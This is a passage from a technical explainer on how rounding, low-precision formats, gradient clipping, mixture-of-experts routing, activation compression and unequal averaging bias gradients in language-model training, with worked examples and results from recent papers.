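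The difference matters most when many small changes have to add up. If a weight starts at 0 and receives 100 updates of 0.3, rounding to nearest after each update leaves it at 0. With stochastic rounding it ends at 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. But a single stochastic rounding is less accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.21 for the value 0.3, compared with 0.09 for rounding to nearest.

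In BF16, the next value after 1 is 1.0078, so rounding to nearest erases any increase smaller than 0.0039 to a weight of 1. An optimiser step of 0.0001 would never change the weight, while stochastic rounding would move it to the next value in about 1.3% of steps. Lowering the learning rate makes rounding to nearest erase more updates. Mixed-precision training preserves these small updates by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounding only the copies it uses in fast calculations, but the gradients still come from rounded numbers.

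### A GPT-2 run that explodes

For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, had reported BF16 runs that went well for thousands of steps before the loss exploded. The failures occurred with flash attention, an efficient way to compute attention. Switching to standard attention or FP32 prevented them but made training less efficient. In a transformer, attention gives each token a score for every token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. Flash attention does this block by block, without storing the full table of scores.

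In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure with a 12-layer GPT-2 model, using AdamW and gradient clipping. They recorded the batch order in a run that failed and reused it in every later experiment, so differences in data could not affect the outcome.

Their search led to a single term in the backward pass. For each token, flash attention calculates a correction c, the inner product of the token's attention output and the loss gradient with respect to that output. Changing one part of the calculation at a time showed where the error came from:

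| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process whole matrices instead of blocks | Loss still explodes |
| Use flash attention only in the second layer | Loss still explodes |
| Use standard attention only in the second layer | Stable |
| Calculate c from the attention weights instead of the output | Stable |
| Calculate the attention output in FP32 and the rest as before | Stable |
| Do so for only six of the layer's 12 attention heads | Stable |
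| Calculate only the product of weights and values in FP32 | Stable |

The two formulas for c are identical in exact arithmetic, so only rounding can explain why one fails and the other doesn't.

### How the rounding became one-sided

To avoid huge numbers, softmax subtracts the largest score from all the scores before applying the exponential function. The highest-scoring token therefore gets a preliminary weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get this weight. Softmax then divides each weight by the sum of the weights.

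A weight of 1 leaves a value unchanged, so the sum contains two BF16 numbers at full size, plus small contributions from other tokens. Adding two BF16 numbers of similar size often gives a result that needs one more bit than BF16 has, which puts it exactly halfway between two BF16 values. The usual rule for ties would round some of these sums up and others down. But in the features that caused trouble, most values were negative, so the small contributions, which the hardware adds in FP32, pushed the sum just past the halfway point, and it rounded away from zero.

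In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399, which lies between the BF16 values −4.6875 and −4.71875. It is past their halfway point, −4.703125, by less than 0.001, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. If the two large numbers had added up to exactly −4.6875, rounding would have removed the same small contributions, and the error would have been less than +0.001. The large negative errors and tiny positive ones don't cancel, so if both cases were equally common, the average error would be about −0.007.

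Weights below 1 don't cause this bias if their digits are irregular enough. Their products with the values then have irregular final digits too, so some round up and others round down.

### How the errors add up

The attention output is now slightly too negative in certain features. The loss gradient with respect to the output also tended to be negative in those features, so the output's error multiplied by the gradient is usually positive. The correction c is therefore usually too large.

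Let e_T be the error in c for token T. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights, which help to determine the attention scores, is, apart from a constant factor,

Σ e_T k_Tᵀ x_T,

where x_T is the token's input to the layer and k_T is the attention-weighted average of the key vectors, the vectors that attention compares with queries to produce scores. Each term is a matrix pointing in a direction set by k_T and x_T, with e_T determining its size and sign. If these directions varied freely, the terms would largely cancel. But Qiu and Yao found that they were very similar for different tokens and at different training steps. The total error is then roughly one fixed matrix times the sum of the e_T.

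This sum was consistently positive from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the failure, so each update pushed the weights a little further in the same wrong direction. The largest singular value of the weight matrix grew, the activations grew with it, and the loss exploded. Ties for the highest score also became more frequent before the loss exploded, which suggests that the problem reinforced itself.

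### A small change to softmax

Qiu and Yao's remedy prevents weights of exactly 1 when scores tie. Subtracting any constant from all the scores leaves the final weights unchanged in exact arithmetic, so softmax doesn't have to subtract the largest score. When at least two scores tie for the maximum, the remedy subtracts between two and eight times that maximum if it is positive, and zero if it is negative.

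For scores of 3, 3 and 1, ordinary softmax subtracts 3 from each score and gets preliminary weights of 1, 1 and 0.135. Subtracting 6 instead gives 0.050, 0.050 and 0.007. Dividing either set by its sum gives 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063.

Always subtracting a slightly larger fixed number would create a new bias, because the largest weights would always round in the same direction. Applying the change when there is no tie is also risky, because a very large maximum could make every weight round to zero, and the final division would then fail.

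With the change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion using either AdamW or Muon. A larger GPT-2 model was stable for 100,000 steps with AdamW. Together with the isolating experiments, these results are strong evidence that biased rounding caused this failure.

Qiu and Yao's work is weaker evidence about other models. They observed the same behaviour on three types of chip, but they studied one failure in GPT-2 and caution that it may not carry over to other architectures, larger models or FP8. They also found tied scores and similar error directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but they don't claim that this model would fail in BF16. They suggest that common stabilisers, such as normalising queries and keys, work by making the error directions less alike, but their experiments did not test this.

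### Random rounding in 4-bit training

FP4 has far larger rounding errors than BF16, and they affect more of the calculation. A linear layer with input X and weights W needs three matrix multiplications. The forward pass computes Y = XWᵀ. The backward pass receives dY, the gradient with respect to the output, and computes dX = dY W for the layer below and dW = dYᵀX for the weights. Each multiplication runs at full speed only if both of its inputs are in 4 bits.

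Stochastic rounding suits the backward pass because each of its products is linear in the incoming gradient. For a given forward pass, if every rounding is independent and correct on average, the final gradient is also correct on average. The forward pass contains nonlinear functions, so stochastic rounding there adds noise without making the result correct on average. For example, stochastically rounding 0.3 to a whole number gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the average square is 0.3 instead of 0.09.

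NVIDIA's experiments fit this explanation. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, stochastic rounding of the gradients kept training stable, while stochastic rounding of the activations or weights made it diverge. For their main test, the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. They describe stochastic rounding of the gradients as essential for convergence at this scale, and the loss worsened when they turned it off partway through.

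Stochastic rounding wasn't enough on its own, because training still diverged when every linear layer used FP4. The full recipe also includes:

- BF16 for about 16% of the linear layers, most of them near the end of the network;
- a random Hadamard transform, which mixes groups of 16 numbers so that one large number doesn't dominate its block, on the inputs to the weight-gradient calculation;
- scales shared by 16 × 16 blocks of weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.

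With this recipe, the 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, although NVIDIA suspects noise in the evaluation.

Most of the remaining gap came from the forward pass. Switching only the forward pass to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, while switching only the backward pass brought no improvement. Once the gradients are unbiased, the main limitation seems to be how accurately 4 bits can represent the weights and activations.

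### TetraJet-v2 and weights that flip

NVIDIA's recipe still rounds the activations to nearest in the backward pass. It also starts from the original activations instead of the rounded ones from the forward pass, so it calculates the gradient of a slightly different function. TetraJet-v2 corrects both problems, uses finer scales for the weights and applies the Hadamard transform in both backward multiplications.

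Chen and colleagues tested these changes on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 52 billion tokens. Training perplexity was 32.42 with NVIDIA's recipe and 31.49 with the basic version of TetraJet-v2. Without either stochastic rounding of the activations or matching them between the two passes, TetraJet-v2 reached 31.80. Adding stochastic rounding alone lowered this only to 31.78. The two corrections for bias therefore supplied about a third of the total improvement over NVIDIA's recipe, almost all of it from the matching.

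Low precision also causes a problem that unbiased gradients don't solve. Late in training, when the learning rate is low, a master weight can settle near the rounding boundary between two FP4 values. If the scaled weight moves from 0.251 to 0.249, its rounded version jumps from 0.5 to 0, and the next small update can reverse this. Chen and colleagues measure how far each master weight and its rounded version move over 50 steps. If the rounded version moves at least eight times as far, they reset the master weight to the rounded value, away from the boundary. On the 150-million-parameter model, this reduced validation perplexity from 35.54 to 34.95.

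The full method also keeps 10% of the activation channels, those with the largest values, in FP8. These are the validation perplexities:

| Model size and training tokens | BF16 | NVIDIA's recipe, all linear layers in FP4 | TetraJet-v2, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million, 52 billion | 45.27 | 50.94 | 47.75 |
| 150 million, 107 billion | 33.49 | 36.73 | 34.95 |
| 370 million, 212 billion | 23.70 | 26.20 | 25.11 |

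Averaged over the three model sizes, TetraJet-v2 closed 51.3% of the gap between BF16 and the best earlier 4-bit method. The comparison puts NVIDIA's recipe at a disadvantage, because that recipe normally keeps some layers in BF16. The gain was smallest for the largest model, where TetraJet-v2 closed about 44% of the gap between BF16 and NVIDIA's recipe, compared with 56% for the smallest.

### A biased choice that helped

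FP4 has no value between 4 and 6, so it poorly represents numbers somewhat below a block's maximum. Four Over Six addresses this by trying two scales for every block. One maps the block's largest number to 6, as usual, and the other maps it to 4. The method keeps whichever scale gives the smaller error.

*Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40. With the usual scale, which rounds to 6.5, the stored values stand for 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39. With a scale of 10, the block becomes 1, 2, 3 and 4, which FP4 represents exactly. For a block of 15, 30, 120 and 180, the usual scale is exact and the alternative is worse.

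Combining this choice of grid with stochastic rounding reintroduces bias. If the true value is 1.2, stochastic rounding to whole numbers gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 otherwise, while rounding to multiples of 1.5 gives 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Both average 1.2. But if the two roundings are independent and the method always keeps the closer result, the average falls to 1.12. The expected squared error also falls, from 0.16 for the better grid alone to 0.072, because the reduction in noise outweighs the small added bias.

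Cook and colleagues tested the method on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The method brought the training loss 13% closer to that of BF16 than NVIDIA's recipe did. For the gradients, they also tried two unbiased alternatives: ordinary stochastic rounding without the choice of scale, and choosing the scale by rounding to nearest before rounding stochastically. Of the three, only the biased version improved on NVIDIA's recipe. They suggest that its smaller total error outweighed the bias, but they did not test this.

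Applying Four Over Six only to the activations, which leaves the gradients unbiased, worked about as well as applying it everywhere, and Cook and colleagues finally recommend this approach. Applying it to activations and weights, or to activations and gradients, did not work as well. Total error alone doesn't explain this pattern, and chance may have contributed to such small differences. The bias did no visible harm in a large run, but the experiments don't show that training needs it.

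### Quartet II, with less noise and no bias

Bias and noise don't always have to be traded against each other. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, propose a rounding method called MS-EDEN that is unbiased but much less noisy than stochastic rounding. It works in three steps:

1. Apply a random Hadamard transform to groups of 128 numbers, then round the result x to the nearest 4-bit values, Q(x).
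2. For every block of 16, calculate the correction factor S = ⟨x, x⟩/⟨x, Q(x)⟩.
3. Multiply the block's scale by S and round the new scale stochastically to FP8.

The random transform spreads the rounding error over all directions, so on average Q(x) points in the same direction as x but has the wrong length, which the factor S corrects. In practice, S lies between 0.94 and 1.06. FP8 is too coarse to store such small corrections exactly, so the scale needs stochastic rounding. The theory guarantees zero bias only for very long vectors, but Panferov and colleagues detected no bias with groups of 128.

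They compared the methods' mean squared errors on Gaussian numbers with a variance of 1:

| Method for NVFP4 | Mean squared error | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.0090 | No |
| Nearest with Four Over Six | 0.0076 | No |
| Stochastic | 0.0235 | Yes |
| Stochastic with Four Over Six | 0.0175 | No |
| MS-EDEN | 0.0094 | Yes |

One test for bias in a real model is to repeat the backward pass on the same batch many times and average the gradients. If the method is unbiased, the squared error of this average keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions. The error kept falling this way for NVIDIA's recipe, TetraJet-v2 and Quartet II, but levelled off with Four Over Six applied to the backward pass.

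Quartet II uses MS-EDEN in the backward pass and Four Over Six in the forward pass, where rounding to nearest is better anyway. The table shows how much each 4-bit method increased the validation loss, measured in bits per byte of text, compared with BF16. The TetraJet-v2 entry is a simplified version without the special treatment of large activations:

| Method | 560 million parameters, 11 billion tokens | 1.9 billion parameters, 38 billion tokens |
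|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe | 1.56% | 1.92% |
| Four Over Six | 1.51% | 1.76% |
| TetraJet-v2, simplified | 1.72% | 1.72% |
| Quartet II | 1.26% | 1.44% |

Quartet II's advantage is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but most differences on benchmark tasks were not statistically significant. Part of the advantage comes from its better forward pass. MS-EDEN consistently beat stochastic rounding in separate tests that quantised only the backward pass, so its lower noise helps too. On the larger model, the biased Four Over Six did better than NVIDIA's unbiased recipe, but Four Over Six also improves the forward pass.

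Rounding takes time, which reduces the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, complete training steps for models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters ran 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16, although matrix multiplication alone could in theory be four times as fast.

### What makes a rounding bias harmful

Rounding errors destroyed the GPT-2 run because they kept the same direction across tokens and training steps. Each error was below 0.4% of the number being rounded, while FP4 errors are many times larger, so the size of individual errors doesn't separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

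Random errors largely cancel over many steps, as they do when many workers average their gradients, but a constant error accumulates. Near a minimum, the gradient of the loss usually counteracts this accumulation, so the bias only shifts the point where training settles. In GPT-2, however, the growing weights seem to have produced more ties and therefore more bias.

Four Over Six did no visible harm over roughly 40,000 steps, possibly because its bias doesn't keep a constant direction. It chooses each block's scale based on the block's 16 numbers, which change with every batch, so the direction of its bias probably changes too. Panferov and colleagues' test can't confirm this because it repeats a single batch, which reveals a bias but doesn't show whether the same bias returns on the next batch. A more informative test would follow the error along fixed directions over many batches, as Qiu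 and Yao did for the query weights.

Small experiments can also miss the problem. NVIDIA found that randomising the Hadamard transform made no difference at 1.2 billion parameters but helped at 12 billion, and that smaller models trained on less data may not need every part of the recipe. The largest models used to test TetraJet-v2 and Quartet II had 370 million and 1.9 billion parameters respectively, so it is unclear how much of each method's advantage would remain in a run as long as NVIDIA's.

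## Clipping, expert routing, compressed activations and unequal averaging

Training software can bias a gradient even when every number has enough precision. It may shorten long gradients, ignore the experts a token wasn't routed to, compress what one part of the model passes to the next, or average texts of different lengths incorrectly. Incorrect averaging is a mistake, and correcting it has almost no downside. The other three save computation or network traffic, or protect training from sudden jumps, so engineers have to weigh the bias against these benefits.

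### Clipping

Gradient clipping limits the length of a gradient to a threshold c. It rescales a gradient g that is longer than c to cg/‖g‖, which has the same direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged.

Without noise, clipping can only slow training down, because it shortens the gradient without changing its direction. When gradients are noisy, clipping can also reverse the direction of their average. Suppose a gradient is +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 1.2. Clipping at 2 turns the +10 into +2 and leaves the −1 unchanged, so the mean becomes 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. For any threshold below 4, the clipped mean is negative and SGD moves in the wrong direction on average.

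Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, base their counterexamples on losses of this kind. Let the loss of a random example be (x + 11)²/2 with probability 0.2 and x²/2 otherwise. At x = −1, this gives the gradients +10 and −1. The average loss has its minimum at x = −2.2, but at a low learning rate clipped SGD settles near these points:

| Threshold c | Resting point | True gradient there |
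|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1.95 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 8.8 or more | −2.2 | 0 |

A high threshold removes the bias for this particular loss. No fixed threshold works for every loss with the same noise variance σ², because an outlier can be larger if it is also rarer. For an L-smooth loss and a learning rate γ of at most 1/(9L), Koloskova and colleagues prove that the smallest expected gradient norm in T steps is at most of order

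min(σ, σ²/c) + σ√(γL) + √(F/(γT)) + F/(γTc),

where F is the initial loss gap. The first term contains neither γ nor T, so it is an error floor. They also prove that the floor is real. For any threshold up to 2σ, some loss makes clipped SGD settle where the true gradient is at least σ/12, and for higher thresholds the figure is σ²/(6c). In their test on a quadratic loss with 100 parameters and skewed noise, lowering the learning rate helped ordinary SGD but not clipped SGD.

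Averaging a batch before clipping makes the floor much lower. The average of B samples has a noise variance of σ²/B, so for high thresholds the floor falls by a factor of B. In the first example, the average of 100 gradients has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.44. It exceeds 4 in fewer than one in ten million batches, so clipping it at 4 has practically no effect. Clipping each sample at 4 before averaging gives a mean of 0, whatever the batch size.

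Differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model, has to clip each sample's gradient separately. Koloskova and colleagues show that larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias from clipping. They also cite experiments in which examples from underrepresented classes had larger gradients, so clipping weakens the influence of those examples the most.

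Language-model training usually clips the gradient averaged over a large batch, which should keep the bias from clipping small. Workers that take local steps clip gradients averaged over their own smaller batches, so their bias should be larger.

### The experts a router doesn't choose

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router gives each token a score for every expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

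In *ProbMoE*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) split the router's gradient into these two parts and point out that ordinary training drops the part for the choice. For any one token, a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, so its derivative is zero. Where the choice does change, the output jumps and has no derivative. But over a large dataset, almost any change to the router sends some tokens to different experts, and the gradient leaves out the effect of that switch on their loss.

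Suppose there are two experts and k = 1. Expert A has a weight of 0.6 and an output of 1. Expert B has a weight of 0.4 and would output 10. The loss is half the squared difference between the layer's output and 4. The router picks A, so the layer outputs 0.6 and the loss is 5.78. With B, the layer would have output exactly 4. But the ordinary gradient reflects only the output of A, and a larger weight for A would bring 0.6 closer to 4. The update therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, which makes the router less likely to select B.

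This calculation does not use B's output. *VER* (2025), which uses mixture-of-experts layers in a vision model for robots, describes the same problem. Inactive experts receive only weak, indirect updates and may never be chosen again, even if they could lower the loss.

A straight-through estimator offers a way around the missing derivative. It chooses experts as usual in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it treats the choice as if it had let every weight through unchanged. The gradient then includes B's output. These are the results for B's score in the example:

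| Method | Gradient | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen expert only | +0.82 | Lowers it |
| Straight-through estimator | −7.34 | Raises it |
| DenseMixer, a variant described below | −1.96 | Raises it |
| Exact gradient if routing were random | −0.90 | Raises it |

The last row assumes that the router picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The expected loss then changes smoothly with the scores, and its gradient is the sum of a part for the choice (−1.39) and a part for the weights (+0.49). The straight-through estimator has the same sign as this gradient but is about eight times as large, so it is biased too. *Principled Top-$k$ Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) derives an unbiased gradient for random choices of k items, also by combining two parts. ProbMoE also picks experts at random during training, but it approximates the gradient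 by using each expert's selection probability in place of the actual choice.

Straight-through estimators need the outputs of all experts, which loses the compute saved by running only a few. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) gives this as the reason typical training neglects the routing gradient.

In *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the missing outputs by replacing each with a running average of that expert's past outputs. In the example, any replacement above 1 for B's output would give the straight-through gradient the right sign. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens, with eight experts and one active per token. It averaged 43.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for ordinary routing, and needed 9% fewer tokens to reach the same perplexity.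 Throughput fell by less than 2%. The method also worked at a learning rate at which ordinary routing did badly.

Panda and colleagues argue that their replacement's error averages to zero. But each expert's running average comes from tokens the router sent to that expert, and it is used for tokens the router sent elsewhere. If the two groups differ, as they should when experts specialise, some bias remains. The averaging rate also needed careful tuning with 32 experts, and many current models have more experts.

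*DenseMixer* instead runs every expert in the forward pass, but only during post-training, where runs are shorter. For Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer, this takes 1.46 times as much computation. The model's average over nine maths, science and coding benchmarks rose from 67.21 to 68.80 at one sampling setting, and by 1.4 to 1.7 points at two others. On a smaller model, running all experts but keeping the ordinary gradient raised the average from 35.44 to 36.12, and adding the new gradient raised it to 38.35, so most of the gain came from the new gradient rather than the extra computation. Training took 9% to 33% longer.

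*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a straight-through estimator in a model with a trillion parameters, but the estimator solves a narrower problem. Many models rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1. The other experts' scores then cancel out and receive no gradient. The estimator leaves out this rescaling in the backward pass, so every score receives a gradient. The formula still contains only the chosen experts' outputs, so the gradient doesn't reflect whether another expert would have done better.

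### Compressed activations

When a model is too large for one device, the devices also have to exchange activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. As with stochastic rounding in the forward pass, compressing them biases the gradient even if the errors average to zero. Let h be an activation and G(h) the gradient that the backward pass returns for it. If compression adds an error with mean zero and variance s², a second-order expansion gives

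E G(h + error) ≈ G(h) + (s²/2) G″(h).

The first-order term vanishes because the error averages to zero, but the second-order term remains unless G is linear. Suppose the next layer squares h and the loss is half the square of the result, so the loss is h⁴/2 and G(h) = 2h³. At h = 1 the true gradient is 2. If compression changes h to 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the gradient is 3.456 or 1.024, and the average is 2.24. The bias of 0.24 equals the second-order term, (0.04/2) × 12. Halving the errors would reduce the bias to a quarter of its size. Zero-mean errors in the gradients sent back between devices cause no such bias, because the backward pass is linear in those gradients.

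In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) use a compression method whose errors don't average to zero. Between pipeline stages, they project each token's activations onto a fixed, randomly chosen subspace and send only the coordinates within it. With 87.5% compression, a stage sends one number in place of eight. An earlier method avoided losing information by forcing the weights to produce only activations inside the subspace, but this made training worse when combined with SparseLoCo, so they dropped that constraint and accepted the loss. Every stage stores a fixed part of the token embeddings, so the pipeline doesn't have to send that part.

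| Parameters | Loss without activation compression | Loss with 87.5% compression |
|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| 512 million | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| 1 billion | 2.747 | 2.910 |

At 1 billion parameters, the loss increase of 0.163 corresponds to 18% higher perplexity. The damage grew with model size, but the largest model also trained on smaller batches and fewer tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the trend. For the 512-million-parameter model, tuning reduced the loss to 2.82, and training on 20% more tokens brought it to 2.78.

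Obeidi and colleagues also tried compressing only half of the replicas. They calculated that this should halve the bias in the averaged pseudo-gradient. At 99.9% compression, it lowered the loss from 3.07 to 3.00, which removed only about a fifth of the increase caused by compression. In ordinary data-parallel training, mixing compressed and uncompressed replicas raised the loss from 2.81 to 2.83. The researchers suggest that local steps let the bias build up, so uncompressed replicas have more of it to correct.

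Ordinary error feedback, which adds the discarded part to the next message, doesn't suit activations because successive activations come from different texts. Adding the part discarded from one text's activations to another's would only introduce a new error. A late correction is still useful for gradients because successive gradients are computed for nearly the same model. AQ-SGD sends the change in each example's activations since the model last saw that example. This relies on repeated examples, but language models see most of their training text only once or a few times.

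Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that feedback does work in tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result. An all-reduce after each attention or feed-forward block sums the partial results, and the model adds the sum to a running hidden state. With 4-bit messages, every all-reduce adds a rounding error to this state. The next all-reduce adds to the same state for the same text, so it can subtract the earlier error.

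If every call makes an error of 0.1, for instance, four calls leave a total error of 0.4, but the total stays at 0.1 if each call also subtracts the error of the previous one. Each GPU compares its own contribution with its share of the result it receives. These differences add up to the rounding error with the sign reversed, so the GPUs can make the correction without sending anything extra. ECHO bases the correction on two moving averages of past errors, one with a longer memory than the other, and keeps separate averages for the forward and backward passes.

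If each call has an error of at most q, N calls can accumulate an error of up to Nq. Xie and colleagues prove that full correction limits the total error in the forward pass to about 2.1q, regardless of the number of layers. Their experiments apply only 75% of the correction, because full corrections tend to overshoot. This limits the worst-case error over their training model's 56 calls to about 16q, compared with 56q without correction. Each correction also arrives one block late, after that block has processed the wrong input, so the block's nonlinear functions can still turn the error into bias.

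The correction clearly helped in tests on finished models. Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 6.07 with 16-bit messages, 6.73 with uncorrected 4-bit messages and 6.36 with ECHO. The evidence for training is weaker. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, ended with a loss of 3.225 using ECHO and 3.197 using 16-bit messages. But the ECHO run had a higher peak learning rate, 0.00035 instead of 0.0003. The same increase lowered the loss by 0.064 in shorter 4-bit runs, so the gap might have been wider at equal rates. The main comparison also has no uncorrected 4-bit run, so it doesn't isolate the correction's effect on training.

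### Unequal averaging

Software often splits a batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another and adds up their gradients before updating the model. This technique, gradient accumulation, saves memory and should give the same gradient as processing the whole batch at once. It doesn't if the software averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those averages.

Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens and the other has 900. The software weights the two micro-batches equally, so each token has a weight of 1/200 in the short one and 1/1,800 in the long one. Every token should have a weight of 1/1,000. If the average gradient is 2 in the short micro-batch and 1 in the long one, the software computes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, but the correct result is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

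The bias disappears if gradients don't depend on length, because the errors then cancel over many batches, but the noise still increases. If the noise in each token is independent, the variance in this example is 2.8 times as high as it should be. If short texts have different gradients from long ones, training minimises a loss that gives short texts too much weight, and taking more steps or lowering the learning rate doesn't correct this.

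Giving every text the same weight can be sensible, but here the weights depended on how the software divided the batch, so users with less memory, who needed more micro-batches, could get a different gradient from the same data.

In October 2024, Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models, drew attention to this error after the researcher Benjamin Marie noticed that accumulated gradients gave worse results than full batches. The error affected several widely used training libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers. Pretraining largely avoids it because texts are usually packed into sequences of equal length. Fine-tuning is affected more because answers differ in length and the loss often excludes padding and the user's question.

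Unsloth and Hugging Face released fixes within days. The corrected software adds up the token losses in each micro-batch and divides the sum by the number of counted tokens in the whole batch. In the example, this gives (100 × 2 + 900 × 1)/1,000 = 1.1. It must count the tokens in all micro-batches before it processes the first one.

Data parallelism can cause the same error when workers hold different numbers of tokens and the all-reduce gives each worker equal weight. To avoid it, the workers also have to sum their token counts, which adds one number to the exchange at each step.

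## How much communication can be saved, and what it costs

Each worker's total traffic is the number of communication rounds needed to reach a given accuracy multiplied by the bits it sends per round, so shorter messages don't reduce traffic if training needs proportionally more of them. *Unbiased Compression Saves Communication in Distributed Optimization* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2023) compares methods by this total. If a compressor makes messages 100 times shorter but training takes 50 times as many rounds, traffic only halves, and the workers have to compute 50 times as many gradients.

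In worst-case theory, compression saves traffic only while gradient noise limits progress. Real gradients are easier to compress than the worst case, but the time saved also depends on the network. Compression has shortened training by roughly 15% in recent data-centre tests, but training a large model over the internet is hardly possible without sending much less data.

### A lower limit on the number of rounds

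Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Bounds and Nearly Optimal Algorithms in Distributed Learning with Communication Compression*, proved how much an algorithm can achieve if it relies only on the contraction factor δ. Like Shyam and Bullins, they considered algorithms that change a parameter only after some gradient or message has had a nonzero entry for it. For n workers and T rounds, with T at least 1/δ², some combination of smooth losses, noisy gradients and compressors leaves every such algorithm with an expected squared gradient of at least the order of

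√(FLσ²/(nT)) + FL/(δT),

where F is the initial loss gap and σ² the noise variance of one worker's gradient. The first term comes from noise and is the same without compression. The second is the cost of compression, which multiplies the noiseless term FL/T by 1/δ. For unbiased compressors with an expected squared error of up to ω‖v‖², the factor is 1 + ω instead. Scaling down such a compressor gives δ = 1/(1 + ω), so neither type has an advantage in the worst case.

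The proof of the second term uses a chain of parameters, as Shyam and Bullins did, but here half the workers hold the odd links and the other half hold the even ones. A worker's gradient reveals at most one new link, and then the worker can't continue, however many local steps it takes, until it receives the next link from the other half.

The compressor is Rand-k with a shared random seed, so every worker sends the same k positions. Each round, these positions include the newest link with probability δ = k/d, so each link takes about 1/δ rounds to find, and T rounds reveal about δT links. If the chain is a few times longer than δT, its last link is probably still missing after T rounds, and the gradient stays large until the workers find it. The links share the initial loss gap F, so the squared gradient is on the order of FL divided by the number of links, or FL/(δT).

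### How long compression dominates the error

The noise term exceeds the compression term once

T > (FL/σ²) × n/δ².

Without the factor FL/σ², this phase lasts n/δ² rounds, or 640,000 for 64 workers and δ = 0.01. At 4 million tokens per batch, the size Zmushko and colleagues used in their largest run, that would take 2.56 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as that run used. Adding workers makes the phase longer, because they average away noise but don't find the links any faster.

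Classic error feedback has a weaker guarantee. Under the bound given earlier, it needs about n³/δ² rounds before noise dominates, or 2.6 billion in this example, even when all workers have identical data.

These figures show how the length of a run grows with n and 1/δ, but they can't be used to predict the length of a particular run. The factor FL/σ² is hard to estimate for a language model and may be far from 1. The constants in the proof are also small, so it guarantees an error of only about 1/16,000 of FL/(δT).

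### Why sparse training does better than the bound

Sparse training worked well long before this theory existed. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) reported shrinking gradients by a factor of 270 to 600 without loss of accuracy in image, speech and language tasks. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the gradient went from 97 MB to 0.35 MB. More recently, SparseLoCo, with eight workers and a density of 3.12%, came within 0.01 of the loss of ordinary data parallelism after 163 rounds, far fewer than n/δ², which is about 8,200 for these values.

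The bound assumes the worst compressor and the worst loss together. Rand-k sends the next link only if it happens to select it at random, while Top-k sends it as soon as its entry is among the k largest. Top-k also usually keeps more of the squared norm than the guaranteed share k/d. For a long Gaussian vector at 1% density, it keeps a share of 0.084, and setting δ to that value reduces 640,000 rounds to about 9,000. This figure is only a rough estimate, because the theorems require the contraction factor to hold for every vector the compressor receives.

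Language-model gradients may be less concentrated in a few entries than the early successes suggest. *DynamiQ* (Han, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2026) tested the sparse method OmniReduce while fine-tuning models with up to about a billion parameters. OmniReduce dropped about half of the gradient in blocks, and the average squared error was between 4.5% and 15.5% of the gradient's squared norm. If the entries were Gaussian, dropping the smallest half individually would lose about 7%. Dropping whole blocks is cruder than dropping single entries, but these gradients were clearly not mostly zeros.

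In *Lower Bounds and Accelerated Algorithms in Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Communication Compression*, He, Huang and colleagues (2023) extend the lower bounds to convex losses and argue that substantially better guarantees require a new property of compressors. Contraction only bounds a compressor's error on its worst input, so a theory that explains Top-k's success would also have to describe the gradients that occur in training.

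### Compressing the same gradient several times

Huang and colleagues also found an algorithm that nearly reaches their bound. In each of R rounds, the worker compresses and sends whatever part of the gradient is still missing. The expected squared error is then at most (1 − δ)ᴿ times the gradient's squared norm. With Top-1, the vector (5, −3, 1, −1) from the section on compression would take four rounds to arrive in full.

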